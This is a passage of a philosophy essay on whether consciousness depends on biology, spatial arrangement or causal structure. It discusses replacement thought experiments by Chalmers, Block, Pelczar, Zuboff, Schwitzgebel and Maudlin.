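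Schwitzgebel's objection becomes stronger when we consider how introspection could work physically. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar compares introspection of beliefs to the temperature gauge on a car's dashboard. The gauge depends on a thermometer attached to the engine, so if the thermometer comes loose, the gauge can give the wrong temperature. Pelczar thinks that a sane and sober person could not, however, miss a sudden change in experience. But if introspection of experience also works through signals, a substitute that sends the normal signals will produce the normal reading, whatever has happened to the experience.

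So the premises about introspection are not neutral, because a defender of X has a reason to expect them to fail in exactly these patients. Surgeons designed the chips to send the signals that experience used to send. But we know that introspection is reliable in ordinary people largely because their reports are consistent and fit with their other abilities, and Joe passes the same tests. The defender has to say that these tests stop working when chips replace neurons.

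### Could anything else do a neuron's job?

A chip that behaves just like the neuron it replaces may be impossible. Besides firing, a neuron responds to hormones, releases several kinds of chemical and changes its connections over time, so a device that copied only its firing would soon behave differently.

Chalmers replies that his principle covers only functional isomorphs. If silicon can't copy what neurons do, a silicon brain is not an isomorph, and the principle implies nothing about whether it is conscious. If other brain cells, such as glia, contribute, they also count as components that the surgeons have to replace. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is even consistent with a world in which only systems made of neurons, glia and the like are conscious, because the laws of nature allow nothing else to have the right organization.

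Rosa Cao argued for something close to this in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022). Pelczar contrasts her view with Ned Block's. Both think that consciousness may require biology, Cao because she thinks only biological material can carry out the functions that minds need, and Block because he thinks biology contributes something besides function. If Cao is right, a working substitute for X is physically impossible, so Maria can't have the twin that creates the problem. But her view doesn't support the idea that a property matters apart from its function. If someone did build a perfect replacement, her view would give no reason to deny that it was conscious.

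The strength of Cao's argument depends on how exact the copy has to be. If a rough copy is enough, replacements already exist for some parts of the body, and Chalmers expects artificial neurons to be possible in principle. If the copy must match the neuron molecule by molecule, perhaps only another neuron would do. Chalmers thinks there must be at least some pairs of systems where one can be gradually turned into the other, and that it would be arbitrary to accept his principle for those pairs and reject it for the rest. Someone who agrees with Cao can accept the principle for every pair it covers and add that it covers few.

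### Block's electrical and hydraulic computers

A defender of X who accepts that a perfect substitute is possible needs another reply, and Block's comparison of an electrical computer with a hydraulic one provides it. *Concepts of Consciousness* uses the comparison to illustrate a disagreement about the mind. People who take the computational approach bet that such differences in physical realization don't matter to consciousness, while people who take the biological approach bet that they do.

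The hydraulic computer needs its fluid even though the electrical one works without it. Similarly, the success of Maria's chips would not show that X did nothing in her brain. This removes a bad argument against X, but it gives no positive reason to think that experience is like the fluid rather than the computation. Block (2001), in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, treats this as an open question with two legitimate sides. Some theorists hold that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of its systems. Block asks how they know that the broadcasting makes it conscious, rather than something about the biology that carries out the broadcasting in humans.

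It is less clear whether a working X solves the problem of luck, since the twin with the substitute makes the same report as Maria. But a false report is now much harder to produce. Removing an idle property would be enough, whereas removing a working one disrupts Maria's brain, and her reports stay the same only if engineers fit an exact substitute. Similarly, a cashier who accepts a genuine banknote would also have accepted a perfect forgery, but we wouldn't call her merely lucky if nobody has ever made one and she would have refused a blank piece of paper. In a world without artificial neurons, people's reports of pain could be reliable in the same way. The brains that make these reports also need X to work, which is a good explanation of why they have it.

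The cashier checks features that a perfect forgery would share, and the parts of Maria's brain that control speech respond to signals that a substitute for X would also send. A neuroscientist would cite those signals to explain why she calls her pain sharp or hard to describe. The same explanation would apply if the substitute sent them, even though X feels like something and the substitute doesn't. It is therefore still a coincidence that the part sending the signals is also the part that feels.

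A physicalist can reply that pain simply is X at work, so there is no coincidence to explain, just as there is none between water and H₂O. In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (2002), Block thinks there is something right about this kind of answer but finds it unsatisfying, because we have no idea how one property could be both a felt quality and an oscillation in the brain.

### Does the view collapse into functionalism?

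If X matters because of what it does, a functionalist can claim X as part of the function. *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post about Block's view, makes this objection. Whatever fills a role has a lower-level causal role of its own. For instance, a transmitter molecule carries a signal between neurons by binding to a receptor, and binding is also a role. According to the post, the dispute is really about which layer of function is crucial, and crucial to what. If that layer is crucial to behaviour, X must affect behaviour through known mechanisms, and another realizer could contribute to the same mechanisms.

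According to Block, Daniel Dennett made the same move. If someone objects that the brain's broadcasting needs human biochemistry, Dennett can describe the broadcasting in more detail until the description includes the biochemistry. Block answers that this has to stop at basic physics, because there is no lower level to describe. Even there, one role can still have two realizers. Using older physics to simplify his example, he says that electrons and anti-electrons have the same causal role. Any functional definition of an electron therefore also fits an anti-electron, which he calls an "ersatz" realizer.

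Block is right that functional roles are distinct from whatever realizes them at every level of description. But this is little help to someone who thinks that neurotransmitters matter to consciousness. Once a functionalist includes every chemical role in the description, the two can disagree only about cases like a brain made of antimatter, and it is hard to see why anyone would deny that such a brain was conscious.

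A better test is a digital computer that simulates every molecule in Maria's brain. A computational functionalist who retreats to the grain of molecules has to say that the computer has Maria's experience, because it performs the right computation. Someone who thinks that the chemistry itself matters can say that the computer feels nothing, because no transmitter in it binds to any receptor. These views differ even though they agree about the grain, so the charge of collapse succeeds only against a defender of X who would accept the simulation as conscious.

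Even then, the result might be functionalism in the wide sense, which is weaker than computational functionalism. *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* explains that a functionalist can insist on a real body and on particular kinds of physical input and output. The functionalist must hold that what matters about the internal states is their abstractly specified causal relations, but it does not follow that a digital computer could be conscious.

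Block resists collapse by distinguishing filling a role from being the state that normally fills it. He defines "provocativity" as having some property that makes bulls angry. Being red is one way to have it, but an object that angers bulls by its smell is not therefore red. Likewise, pain might consist in the neural state that fills its role in humans. In that case, something else could fill the same role without being real pain.

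This makes the position consistent, but a non-functionalist has to add at least two things to make it convincing. One is a description of X that goes beyond what X does. Without it, we can't tell whether a different ion, or a synthetic molecule of the same shape, is still X or a substitute for it. Block admits that people can agree that two neural properties are distinct but disagree about whether they are variants of a single property.

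The non-functionalist also needs a reason to think that X itself, rather than the work it does, makes the difference. This is very hard to find, because any difference in experience that a person can report is also a difference in processing. A reason might come from comparing conscious and unconscious processing in human brains. Block (2001) discusses patients whose visual areas respond as strongly to a face they say they can't see as to one they can, so something besides the strength of the response must explain why they see only one of them. He mentions synchronised firing as a candidate and thinks that, on one natural way of filling in the details, it would require a specific biological realization. A functionalist can reply that synchrony is a pattern of timing, which chips could copy. The non-functionalist would then have to show that the biology explains better than the timing does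 which responses are conscious.

### The argument from aliens

Schwitzgebel presents biological naturalists with a related dilemma in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* Some of them think that computers, because they lack something like a metabolism, can't achieve a broad capacity that consciousness requires. These naturalists have to name the capacity and show that computers could never have it. Schwitzgebel finds this difficult, because most of the leading scientific candidates, such as a global workspace, self-monitoring and the integration of large amounts of information, look achievable. (Supporters of integrated information theory would object to the last example, since they think conventional hardware integrates information in the wrong way.) Any of these naturalists who think frogs are conscious would also have to say that no ordinary computer could ever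 match a frog in this capacity.

Other biological naturalists think that a computer could match a frog or a person in every broad capacity and still lack some low-level process that consciousness requires. Schwitzgebel objects that consciousness would then play no important psychological role. Two creatures could learn, talk, cooperate and plan for the future equally well, even though only one of them felt anything. If the naturalist answers that the low-level process does make a psychological difference, the view again becomes a claim about what computers can't do. Schwitzgebel doesn't rule out a creature that plans without feeling anything, but he thinks the burden of proof is on those who believe it's possible.

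Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober add an argument about aliens. The observable universe is so large that behaviourally sophisticated creatures have plausibly evolved in it many times, in many different materials. Supposing that only humans and perhaps a few others are conscious, while the rest just behave as if they were, would violate what they call Copernican mediocrity, the assumption that our place in the universe is not special. So consciousness probably doesn't require our particular amino acids. Schwitzgebel asks why a biological naturalist who allows some variation in material should consider silicon chips too different.

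The aliens are hypothetical, and a sceptic can object that Schwitzgebel and Pober assume what is in question, that sophisticated behaviour is good evidence of consciousness whatever produces it. Their argument also counts against some candidates much more than others. If X is a particular molecule, most aliens presumably lack it. If X is a certain kind of electric field, or a dense arrangement of interacting cells, evolution might have produced it repeatedly, as it did eyes. Humans would then be typical of conscious creatures, but a computer could still lack X and therefore not be conscious.

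### A spreadsheet in place of the visual cortex

Michael Pelczar uses the dancing argument to defend a view that Chalmers doesn't hold. Chalmers replaces a circuit with one that has the same internal organization, whereas Pelczar's replacement only has to match the original's inputs and outputs.

Pelczar imagines Blocky, whose brain is exactly like yours except that an automated Excel workbook does the work of the visual cortex. The workbook looks up each pattern of incoming signals in a gigantic table, sends out the pattern listed beside it, and opens whichever sheet the table specifies next. It responds to every input just as your visual cortex would. A switch can swap the two, giving Blocky your visual cortex and you his workbook. Pelczar argues as follows.

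1. Suppose that Blocky's visual experience could change when someone flips the switch.
2. His beliefs could not change, because the rest of his brain receives the same signals as before.
3. So he could believe that his visual experience was steady while it was changing dramatically.
4. No sane, sober person could be so wrong about this. So his experience does not change.
5. After the switch, Blocky's brain is physically just like yours was, so he has the experience you had. Since nothing changed, he already had it when he was using the workbook.

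Pelczar applies the same reasoning to other kinds of experience. He concludes that if a brain is disposed to produce the same motor outputs from the same sensory inputs as a human brain, and its input and output surfaces are in the same states, then it has human experience. This would apply to Blockhead, a hypothetical creature whose whole brain is a lookup table. If Pelczar is right, machines could be conscious while resembling us much less than Chalmers thinks necessary.

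The step about beliefs is open to doubt. Pelczar supports it by arguing separately that a person's beliefs depend only on the brain's inputs and outputs, a view few philosophers of mind accept. But much of his case doesn't depend on this step. The areas of Blocky's brain that produce his judgments about colour are presumably outside the visual cortex, and they consist of ordinary neurons that receive ordinary signals. If Chalmers trusts these judgments when a chip replaces the visual cortex, he needs a reason not to trust them when a workbook replaces it.

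Pelczar takes the argument as evidence that lookup tables can see. Someone who is sure that they can't may conclude instead that the dancing argument proves too much, and that a patient who has lost an experience can still give a normal-sounding report if a good enough substitute sends the right signals. That would help the defender of X, because Chalmers could no longer rely on the patient's failure to notice.

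### The price of each position

Chalmers points out that surgeons might one day be able to install the switch in his own head. He already knows he would say that the apple stayed red throughout. He admits that this would not be a proof but thinks it would be hard to dispute. He seems to overstate how strong this evidence would be. If the silicon circuit is a perfect substitute, people who think his experience would change also predict that he would say it stayed the same, so his report can't help decide between them and Chalmers. The operation could test Cao's view, however. If every chip that surgeons tried left the patient confused or slow, we would have some evidence that only neurons can do what neurons do.

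Replacement cases can show what each position requires its defenders to accept, and Chalmers claims no more for them. He compares them to Schrödinger's cat, which didn't settle the interpretation of quantum mechanics but which every interpretation has to deal with. A defender of X has to accept either that someone like Joe could be wrong about nearly everything he feels, or that replacing a single neuron could switch experience off.

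Chalmers's view also has an implication that is hard to believe. He imagines replacing neurons with tiny people who pass messages to one another. Each person then takes on more tasks and keeps written records, until one person does everything with marks on paper. He thinks that if the causal organization survives, the whole system of person and paper has the experience of the original brain, including the headache at the basketball game. He replies that it is no less surprising for a hundred billion neurons to be conscious. That is a fair reply, but we have independent evidence about the neurons, because we have brains and know that we feel pain.

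## Thought experiments that separate and rearrange neurons

In Chalmers's thought experiment, surgeons replace each neuron with a chip in exactly the same place, so the experiment can't test whether location matters. Other thought experiments move the parts.

### What "spatial arrangement" could mean

The simplest candidate is absolute location, the place a neuron occupies regardless of where anything else is. It is a poor candidate because the Earth carries every brain around the Sun at about 30 km per second. If absolute location affected experience, everyone's experience would be changing all the time without anyone noticing. Turning the whole brain makes no obvious difference either, since colours look the same when a person lies down.

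The remaining candidates are three relations between the parts of a brain: distance, relative position and contact. Relative position includes direction, such as whether a neuron lies above, beside or between others. Contact means that the parts touch or at least belong to one unbroken piece of tissue. These relations can vary separately. Inflating a brain to twice its size doubles every distance but preserves the directions. If we swap two neurons and stretch their connections so that each keeps its old partners, their relative position changes, but neurons still fill the same set of places. A clean cut a hundredth of a millimetre wide breaks contact but leaves the distances almost the same.

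The cut also stops signals from crossing, which changes the causal connections, and moving two neurons apart can delay their signals, which changes the timing. A good thought experiment about spatial arrangement has to keep causal connections and timing fixed.

### Zuboff's story

In Arnold Zuboff's short story *The Story of a Brain* (1981), scientists give up these relations one after another. A rich young man learns that a disease is rotting his whole body except his nervous system. His scientist friends put his brain in a nutrient bath and attach a machine that can make its neurons fire in any pattern. They disagree about whether neural activity causes experience or is experience, but they all think it determines what he experiences, so that if they induce the activity of someone looking through a hole in a frozen pond, he will see the pond.

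One night a drunken watchman stumbles into the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres. Healing would take two months, so a scientist called Bert suggests connecting the severed neurons with tiny wires. His colleague Cassander worries that the group, having decided that the man's experience requires neither his body nor a real pond, is about to drop *proximity* as well. He thinks closeness may be necessary for a single experience, rather than just the usual way of getting the hemispheres to work together. The others ask how the hemispheres could detect the wires, which would leave no trace in the parts of the brain responsible for speech or thought. If someone attached a mouth, the man would use it to say how much fun he was having. Cassander's only reply is to mutter about the disruption of some "experiential field".

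The wires fail for a different reason. Impulses would take slightly longer to cross than before, while the rest of the brain ran at its normal speed, so the pattern would be garbled. Radio has the same problem. Bert then realises that the scientists can program the whole pattern in advance, giving each hemisphere a device that plays the impulses it would have received from the other. No impulse has to cross the gap, so none arrives late, and the two halves can sit in laboratories on opposite sides of town. This removes *causal connection*, and Cassander protests that activity in one half no longer helps to cause activity in the other. He is told, as before, that it makes no difference to any neuron whether its impulse came from another neuron or from a recording.

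The scientists next drop *synchrony*, the condition that both hemispheres run at the same time. Since neither hemisphere affects the other, one laboratory can play its half of the pattern a day after the other laboratory does. Cassander also wants the hemispheres to keep facing each other, a condition he calls topology, but the scientists ignore him.

Ten centuries later, billions of people want to take part, so each neuron has its own bath and its own attendant. New Cassanders ask that the neurons at least keep their *relative position* as the brain spreads out. People answer with scorn that no single neuron could register where it is in relation to the others. (The attendants do care about the order and timing of the firings. This condition has crept back in without anyone thinking about why.)

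An attendant called Spoilar then replaces his worn-out neuron with a fresh one of the same type, which drops the neuron's *identity* as a requirement. This seems harmless, because metabolism is always replacing a neuron's matter. But when another attendant's bath breaks, Spoilar sees that his own neuron could stand in for the missing one without moving, since its position doesn't matter. It could fire once for the other man's experience and again later for his own. If the order of firing doesn't matter either, one neuron of each type, firing once, would be enough for every possible experience. Neurons like that are already firing in ordinary heads, so the project would be unnecessary.

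A second attendant, also called Spoilar, reaches the same conclusion after vandals kill the neurons around him. He notices that all the firings the dead neurons would have supplied already occur in the heads of the people inspecting the damage. His own experiences might then be only scattered firings, with no brain of the kind he believes he has. But he learned about brains through those experiences, so he concludes that physiology undermines itself, "unless Cassander is right, to some extent".

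Zuboff's conclusion is therefore conditional. Either experience requires some of the conditions that the scientists dropped, or the neural theory destroys the evidence for itself. The story doesn't settle which conditions those are, and this limits its use to someone who thinks that spatial arrangement matters. The absurd ending depends on dropping causal connection. If neurons have to act on one another, stray firings in other people's heads don't add up to anyone's experience, whether they are near or far apart. So a reader can accept Bert's wires, reject his recordings and avoid the ending without requiring proximity. (Whether a replay can have experience is a separate dispute about causal structure.)

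### How would a neuron know?

The scientists' standard reply assumes that nothing can affect experience unless some neuron registers it. This begs the question against the many realists who think that experience depends on a relation between neurons. Three stones can form a triangle even though no stone registers the other two. The reply also counts against the scientists' own theory. They think the overall pattern of impulses determines their friend's experience, but each neuron registers only the impulses that reach it. If a fact that no neuron registers can't affect experience, the pattern can't either, which brings us close to Spoilar's one neuron of each type.

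Their remark about the mouth is a better argument because it raises the problem of the idle property. If proximity had no effect in the brain, the man would report the same fun with or without it, and his reports would be true only by luck.

However, this only shows that proximity must have some effect in an ordinary brain, and it may well have one, since ephaptic coupling should weaken with distance. The scientists' machine would then have to reproduce that effect artificially. A defender of proximity could compare the machine to the chip that replaces X in Maria's twin, and say that both preserve the reports without the experience.

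In *Minds and Material Composition*, Blackmon (2010) develops the scientists' question more carefully. He first imagines a single neuron placed inches outside the brain, and then miles away, with circuits delivering all its signals on time. He then imagines a computer firing every neuron on a schedule, so that no neuron affects any other. Blackmon says this "de-integrated" brain has the normal *pattern* of activation but not a *spread* of activation, in which neurons trigger one another.

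Blackmon imagines that the neurons stay in their normal places under the computer's control, and that the computer then hands over to ordinary signals. If consciousness requires spread, the person would suddenly become conscious, although no neuron did anything different. He thinks this "looks like nothing but magic". He compares the change to a woman in San Francisco becoming a widow when her husband dies in New York. She has a new property, but nothing has happened to her physically.

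This comparison seems to support the other side, because the couple has changed even though the woman has not. If experience belongs to the whole brain and not to any one neuron, the brain is like the couple, and a change in how its parts are related is a real physical change in the thing that has the experience. The complaint about magic still has some force, because the change makes no difference to anything the person says. Blackmon ends by suggesting, speculatively, that the signals between neurons are part of what has the experience, or even all of it. On that view, the signals have to travel, but they can travel any distance.

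### How far apart can the parts be?

The objection that stopped Bert's wires was about timing, and we can check it with numbers. Light covers 300,000 km per second in a vacuum, so every 300 km adds 1 millisecond. A distance of 20,000 km, halfway around the Earth, adds about 67 milliseconds. (Light in a glass fibre is about a third slower and would need about 100.)

Signals in the brain travel much more slowly than light. Suppose a nerve fibre between the hemispheres is 10 cm long and conducts at 10 metres per second. An impulse would take 10 milliseconds to cross it. A thinner fibre of the same length that conducts at 1 metre per second would take 100 milliseconds.

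If engineers only splice wires into the cut fibres, as Bert proposes, any extra length adds a small delay. But if they replace the whole fibre with a faster link, the signal can travel farther in the 10 milliseconds the fibre normally takes. Blackmon likewise says that a long fibre-optic circuit could keep pace with a short neural one. A radio signal travels 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, so one hemisphere could be in Madrid and the other in Warsaw, with a device at each end to delay signals that arrive early. Neighbouring neurons could be at most 300 km apart if one normally affects the next within 1 millisecond.

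| Distance between parts | Signal time at the speed of light | Slowing needed if the connection normally takes 10 ms | Slowing needed if it normally takes 1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 km | 1 ms | none | none |
| 3,000 km | 10 ms | none | 10 times |
| 20,000 km | 67 ms | about 7 times | 67 times |
| 384,000 km (Earth to Moon) | 1.3 s | about 130 times | about 1,300 times |

Beyond these limits, scattering the neurons changes the computation. Suppose that a neuron in the left hemisphere fires only if a signal from a neighbour and a signal from the right hemisphere reach it within a few milliseconds of each other, and that they normally arrive together. If the right hemisphere is 20,000 km away, its signal arrives 57 milliseconds late and the neuron does not fire. If the patient then lost consciousness, a computational functionalist could explain it by the change in computation, without mentioning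 distance.

The remedy is to slow every process by the same factor. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, and suppose that it changes according to

x′(t) = f(x(t), x(t − d)),

where d is the time a signal takes to arrive. Now let the brain run s times slower, so that its state is y(t) = x(t/s). Then

y′(t) = (1/s) · f(y(t), y(t − sd)).

This is the same equation with every rate divided by s and every delay multiplied by s. The brain goes through the same states in the same order, and only the rate changes. With s = 67, neurons that normally affect each other within a millisecond could be 20,000 km apart, and a second of ordinary thought would take 67 seconds.

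Everything has to slow by the same factor, including the chemistry inside each neuron and the signals from the senses. Real neurons probably can't be slowed this evenly, since cooling a brain slows some processes more than others, so this version would need artificial neurons. But engineers wouldn't need to slow anything if they kept the parts within a few hundred kilometres of each other. Within that range, they could change the distances without changing the causal connections, timing or computation.

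Blackmon also describes a brain whose neurons are spread from Mars to Venus. Even when the planets are closest, light takes nearly seven minutes to travel between them. The brain can run at normal speed only because the computer fires each neuron on a schedule and nothing has to pass between the neurons.

### Block's nation of China

Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) contains the best-known example of a mind spread over a large area. Block starts with a human body whose skull contains a group of little men instead of a brain. A card on the wall shows the system's current state, and lights show which nerve signals are coming in. One man's only task is to wait until the card shows G and light I17 goes on, then press button O191 and change the card to M. Together, the men carry out a *machine table* that describes you, which lists what the system does next for every combination of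 state and input.

Block then replaces the men with the population of China, about a billion people at the time. For an hour, the people communicate by radio with one another and with the artificial body, while satellites display the current state. An hour is long enough because a machine table also specifies what the system would have done with other inputs. Block doubts that such a system has qualia and takes this as a reason to doubt functionalism.

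His doubt doesn't seem to come from distance. He treats the nation and the men in the skull as versions of the same system and doubts that either has experience, even though the men are all inside one head. He also finds nothing absurd in a person whose brain is connected to the body by radio, and he imagines clinics that remove brains for cleaning while their customers go about their business.

The nation is not a good test of spatial arrangement because it differs from a brain in many other ways. Its parts are people, and each of them follows one line of a table instead of doing what a neuron does. Someone also designed it to imitate a human being, and Block thinks this explains its screams and winces better than pain does. A billion people may also be far too few. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports that Paul and Patricia Churchland argued an adequate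 version would need at least 10^30,000,000 people. Using one person per neuron would take only about a hundred billion, but that would be a different thought experiment, and people might not have the same intuition about it.

Critics also object that the nation would be too slow to hold a conversation. Most of the delay would come from the people, who need perhaps 200 milliseconds to press a button, whereas a radio signal crosses 5,000 km in about 17. Block replies that it's hard to see why speed should matter. We might meet intelligent creatures who seemed almost motionless until we watched them in time-lapse films, and they might need to slow down films of us. His reply seems right, and it also applies to the scattered brain that runs 67 times slower than normal.

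### Supersquids

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2014) describes a case that changes distance and contact without changing as much else. He imagines intelligent sea animals, called supersquids, on a planet near Sirius. A supersquid has a thousand tentacles, and most of its brain is distributed among them. Its nerves carry light instead of electrochemical impulses, which keeps activity in different tentacles closely synchronised.

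Supersquids can also detach their limbs. Each detached limb keeps doing its share of the thinking while it hunts, exchanging light signals with the head and the other limbs. Each squid uses its own wavelength, so the limbs of several squids can mingle without their thoughts getting mixed up. Supersquids write about their dreams and emotions, have philosophers who disagree about consciousness, and report a single, unified stream of experience.

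Schwitzgebel thinks that a materialist should accept these reports. He calls the prejudice against things with visible gaps between their parts *contiguism*. He argues more broadly that if we give up contiguism and accept that rabbits are conscious, we should probably accept that the United States is conscious too. But someone can agree with him about supersquids and reject that conclusion, because the United States differs from a brain in many ways besides having gaps.

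When one of a squid's limbs swims away, it loses contact with the body and the distance between them grows. When two limbs swim past each other, their relative position changes too. If any of these relations determined what the squid experienced, its experience would change as its limbs moved, even though its thinking and reports stayed the same. Light travels about 225 km through water in a millisecond, so limbs a few kilometres apart would cause almost no delay.

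Block's reason for discounting the nation's screams doesn't apply to supersquids. Nobody designed them to imitate us, so we can't explain away their talk about experience as mimicry. A sceptic can still say that evolution produced the talk without the experience, but would then need to explain why human brains are different. Answering that the parts of a human brain are close together would assume the view the sceptic is supposed to be defending.

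Andy Clark has suggested that consciousness depends on rapid, high-bandwidth synchrony between neurons, which the connections between a brain and its surroundings currently can't match. Supersquids satisfy this timing requirement, but Schwitzgebel doubts that it holds for every possible creature. He imagines planet-sized aliens whose internal signals take hours to arrive, and sees no principled reason to deny them experience if they act much as we do. If everything else in such an alien were equally slow, it would be another case of the same process at a different rate.

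### Do conscious things have to be in one piece?

Some philosophers think that our ordinary concept of a conscious being excludes scattered ones. The debate starts from David Barnett's claim, which most people accept, that a pair of people can't have an experience of its own. Barnett infers that conscious beings must be simple, meaning that they have no parts (Mills 2020, *Consciousness and Topology*). That would rule out almost every materialist account of what we are. In *The Naive Topology of the Conscious Subject* (2012), Rory Madden offers a less drastic explanation, that our naive conception requires a conscious being to be topologically integrated. Roughly, you must be able to travel from any part of it to any other without breaking its boundary (Chomanski 2019). A pair of people fails this test, and so does a supersquid while its detached limbs are hunting.

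A more ordinary explanation of why the pair has no experience is that two people exchange far less information than two halves of a brain do. Lack of physical contact doesn't seem to be the reason, because nobody thinks that two people become conscious as a pair by holding hands.

Contact is also hard to define at the scale of cells. At most synapses, a narrow fluid-filled gap separates the neurons, and Blackmon points out that, according to physics, the brain is a scattered object like anything else made of molecules. A defender of contiguity can count the fluid as part of the brain, or allow small gaps but not large ones. But they then have to explain why a gap of a few millionths of a centimetre is acceptable and a gap of a metre is not, if signals cross both on time.

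Madden's claim is about how we conceive of conscious beings, and our conception could be wrong. We may not even conceive of them the way he says we do. Chomanski looks at the rubber-hand illusion, in which people feel that a fake hand belongs to them, and at illusions of being in two places at once. He thinks the results provisionally favour Barnett over Madden. Presumably, people who can feel that they are in two places don't find scattered subjects very hard to conceive.

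One could also deny that the nation of China is conscious by ruling that nothing conscious can have conscious parts. Hilary Putnam stipulated something like this to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single subject that feels pain. Block replies with a thought experiment in which tiny people from another part of the universe fly spaceships that imitate our electrons and protons. You settle near them, eat the food and breathe the air there, and after a few years you consist mainly of spaceships. Your synapses work as they always did, so it is hard to believe that you have stopped feeling pain.

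François Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, defends a weaker ban. He proposes that a whole lacks a conscious state if the functional organization that would normally give it that state depends on some of its parts consciously representing the whole. The United States works as it does partly because Americans know about it and care what it does, so on this principle it isn't conscious. A neuron-sized creature that only does a neuron's job doesn't need to know about your mind, so you could still be conscious if your head were full of them. The principle doesn't seem to exclude the nation of China either, because the man who waits for light I17 doesn't need to know about the system he belongs to, and a simple switch could replace him.

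In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel (2016) objects to Kammerer's principle with the case of Leo, who manages video feeds that a conscious group uses to see part of the ocean floor. Leo learns about the group and at first carries on as usual. One day he is depressed and continues only because he doesn't want the group to go blind. His awareness of the group is now arguably necessary for his work, so on one reading of the principle the group stops seeing until Leo cheers up, even though the feeds haven't changed. Kammerer could demand a stricter kind of necessity, but if it is too strict, his principle may never exclude anything.

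Whatever we conclude about Leo, a rule that conscious beings cannot have conscious parts does not support the view that consciousness depends on spatial arrangement. The rule applies equally to people packed into a skull and people scattered across a continent. It also does not count against supersquids being conscious, since their limbs need not be conscious on their own.

### What intuition can't settle

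We can combine the supersquids with Chalmers's switch. Suppose surgeons move a circuit from Maria's visual cortex to a laboratory 100 km away. Links deliver every signal on time and reproduce any effect its neighbours had on it through their electric fields. Maria looks at an apple while the surgeons switch between the distant circuit and an identical one in her head, and she says the apple looks the same throughout. If distance or contact affected her experience enough to change red into blue, she would be missing an enormous change while paying close attention.

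The thought experiment therefore counts against the view that distance or contact matters in itself. If the surgeons also shuffle the neurons within the circuit, it counts equally against the view that relative position does. A defender can still distrust Maria's report, as with the silicon circuit, but must also say how far apart the neurons can be before her experience changes. A sharp limit would be arbitrary, and a gradual one would make her experience fade as the laboratory moved farther away. The position is much easier to defend if closeness matters because of a physical interaction between neighbouring neurons. The surgeons' links would then only imitate that interaction, and its gradual weakening with distance would explain why experience faded.

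Our intuitions don't help much with this choice. Block admits that no physical mechanism seems a plausible seat of qualia, "least of all a brain". We make an exception for brains because we have them, but none of us has one with scattered neurons to compare. Schwitzgebel suggests that the prejudice against things with gaps may be built into the way our visual system picks out objects. If so, we would find a scattered mind absurd whether or not it was possible. Supersquids, though, seem conscious mainly because they talk as we do, and someone who thinks that talk can continue without experience has no reason to trust that impression either.

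## Formal arguments about causal structure and unused parts

In Zuboff's story, scientists replace the impulses between two halves of a brain with recordings. Every neuron fires as before, but neurons in one half no longer cause neurons in the other to fire. Someone who thinks that experience depends only on which neurons fire, and when, has no reason to object to the replacement, but a computational functionalist does, because a sequence of neural activity is not the same as a computation.

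Suppose we film a pocket calculator while someone enters 3 × 3 and gets 9. The film shows the same digits in the same order as the calculator did, but only the calculator multiplies. It would have displayed 12 if the person had entered 3 × 4, whereas the film shows 9 whatever anyone presses while it plays. The two differ in *counterfactual structure*, which is what a system would have done under inputs or states that did not occur.

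### Does a rock run every program?

A *finite automaton* is a machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them, such as a traffic light that alternates between red and green. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object exposed to its surroundings realizes every finite automaton.

Over four minutes, a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its surroundings warm it and pull on it. Suppose its states in those minutes are p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄. We can define "red" as being in p₁ or p₃, and "green" as being in p₂ or p₄. The rock then goes from red to green to red to green, just as the traffic light does. With more states and more complicated definitions, we could match the rock to an automaton that a functionalist considers sufficient for a toothache. Shagrir points out in *computation implementation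 cognition* that the rock and a human being would then have the same functional organization.

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) replies that Putnam's argument fails because the mapping describes only what the rock happened to do. To implement the traffic light, a system must turn green next whenever it is red. If a cloud had covered the sun in the second minute, the rock might have been in some state p₅, which the mapping doesn't include.

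This requirement isn't strong enough on its own. Chalmers noticed that a rock with a clock and a dial inside would satisfy it for any automaton that takes no input. The clock moves reliably from one state to the next, and each setting of the dial stands for a sequence that might have occurred instead. He therefore considers automata whose states have parts, as the state of a brain consists of the states of its neurons. A system that implements such an automaton needs a separate physical part for each of these, and the parts must depend on one another in the right way. No ordinary rock is likely to qualify. (Location enters the definition of computation here, but only slightly. The parts have to be in different places, and it doesn't matter how far apart they are.)

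### Maudlin's lazy machine

If a computation includes what a machine would have done, then parts that never move during a run help to determine what the machine computes. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that this is fatal to a computational theory of consciousness. He considers three claims:

- *Sufficiency*: anything that runs a certain program on a certain input has a certain experience, such as a toothache.
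- *Necessity*: nothing has that experience unless it performs some nontrivial computation.
- *Supervenience*: what a system experiences at a time depends only on its physical activity at that time. Adding an inert object that doesn't interact with the system can't make a difference.

To show that they are inconsistent, Maudlin looks for a machine that does as little as possible while still running the program. He starts with Klara, a clockwork machine whose memory is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. He places the troughs side by side in the order Klara visits them during one run. If Klara visits a trough twice, he adds a second trough and connects the two with a pipe so that they always hold the same amount of water. A simple arm can then move along the row, filling and emptying the troughs exactly as Klara did when it made that run.

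The arm makes the right changes in the right order, but its motion doesn't depend on what the troughs contain. If one of them had been full instead of empty, the arm would have carried on in the same way, like the film of the calculator. By necessity, then, the moving arm has no toothache.

Maudlin next adds the missing counterfactual structure. He puts a complete copy of Klara beside each trough, in the state Klara would have reached at that point, with a block of wood jamming its gears. A chain runs from the block to a float in the trough. The float stays still as long as the water is at the expected level. If the level is different, the float moves and pulls out the block, that copy of Klara takes over, and the arm stops.

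He calls the whole machine Olympia. It would respond to any input just as Klara would, so it runs the program and, by sufficiency, has a toothache. But on the original input, no float moves and the copies of Klara stand motionless. Only the arm is active, and the arm had no toothache on its own, so by supervenience Olympia can't have one either.

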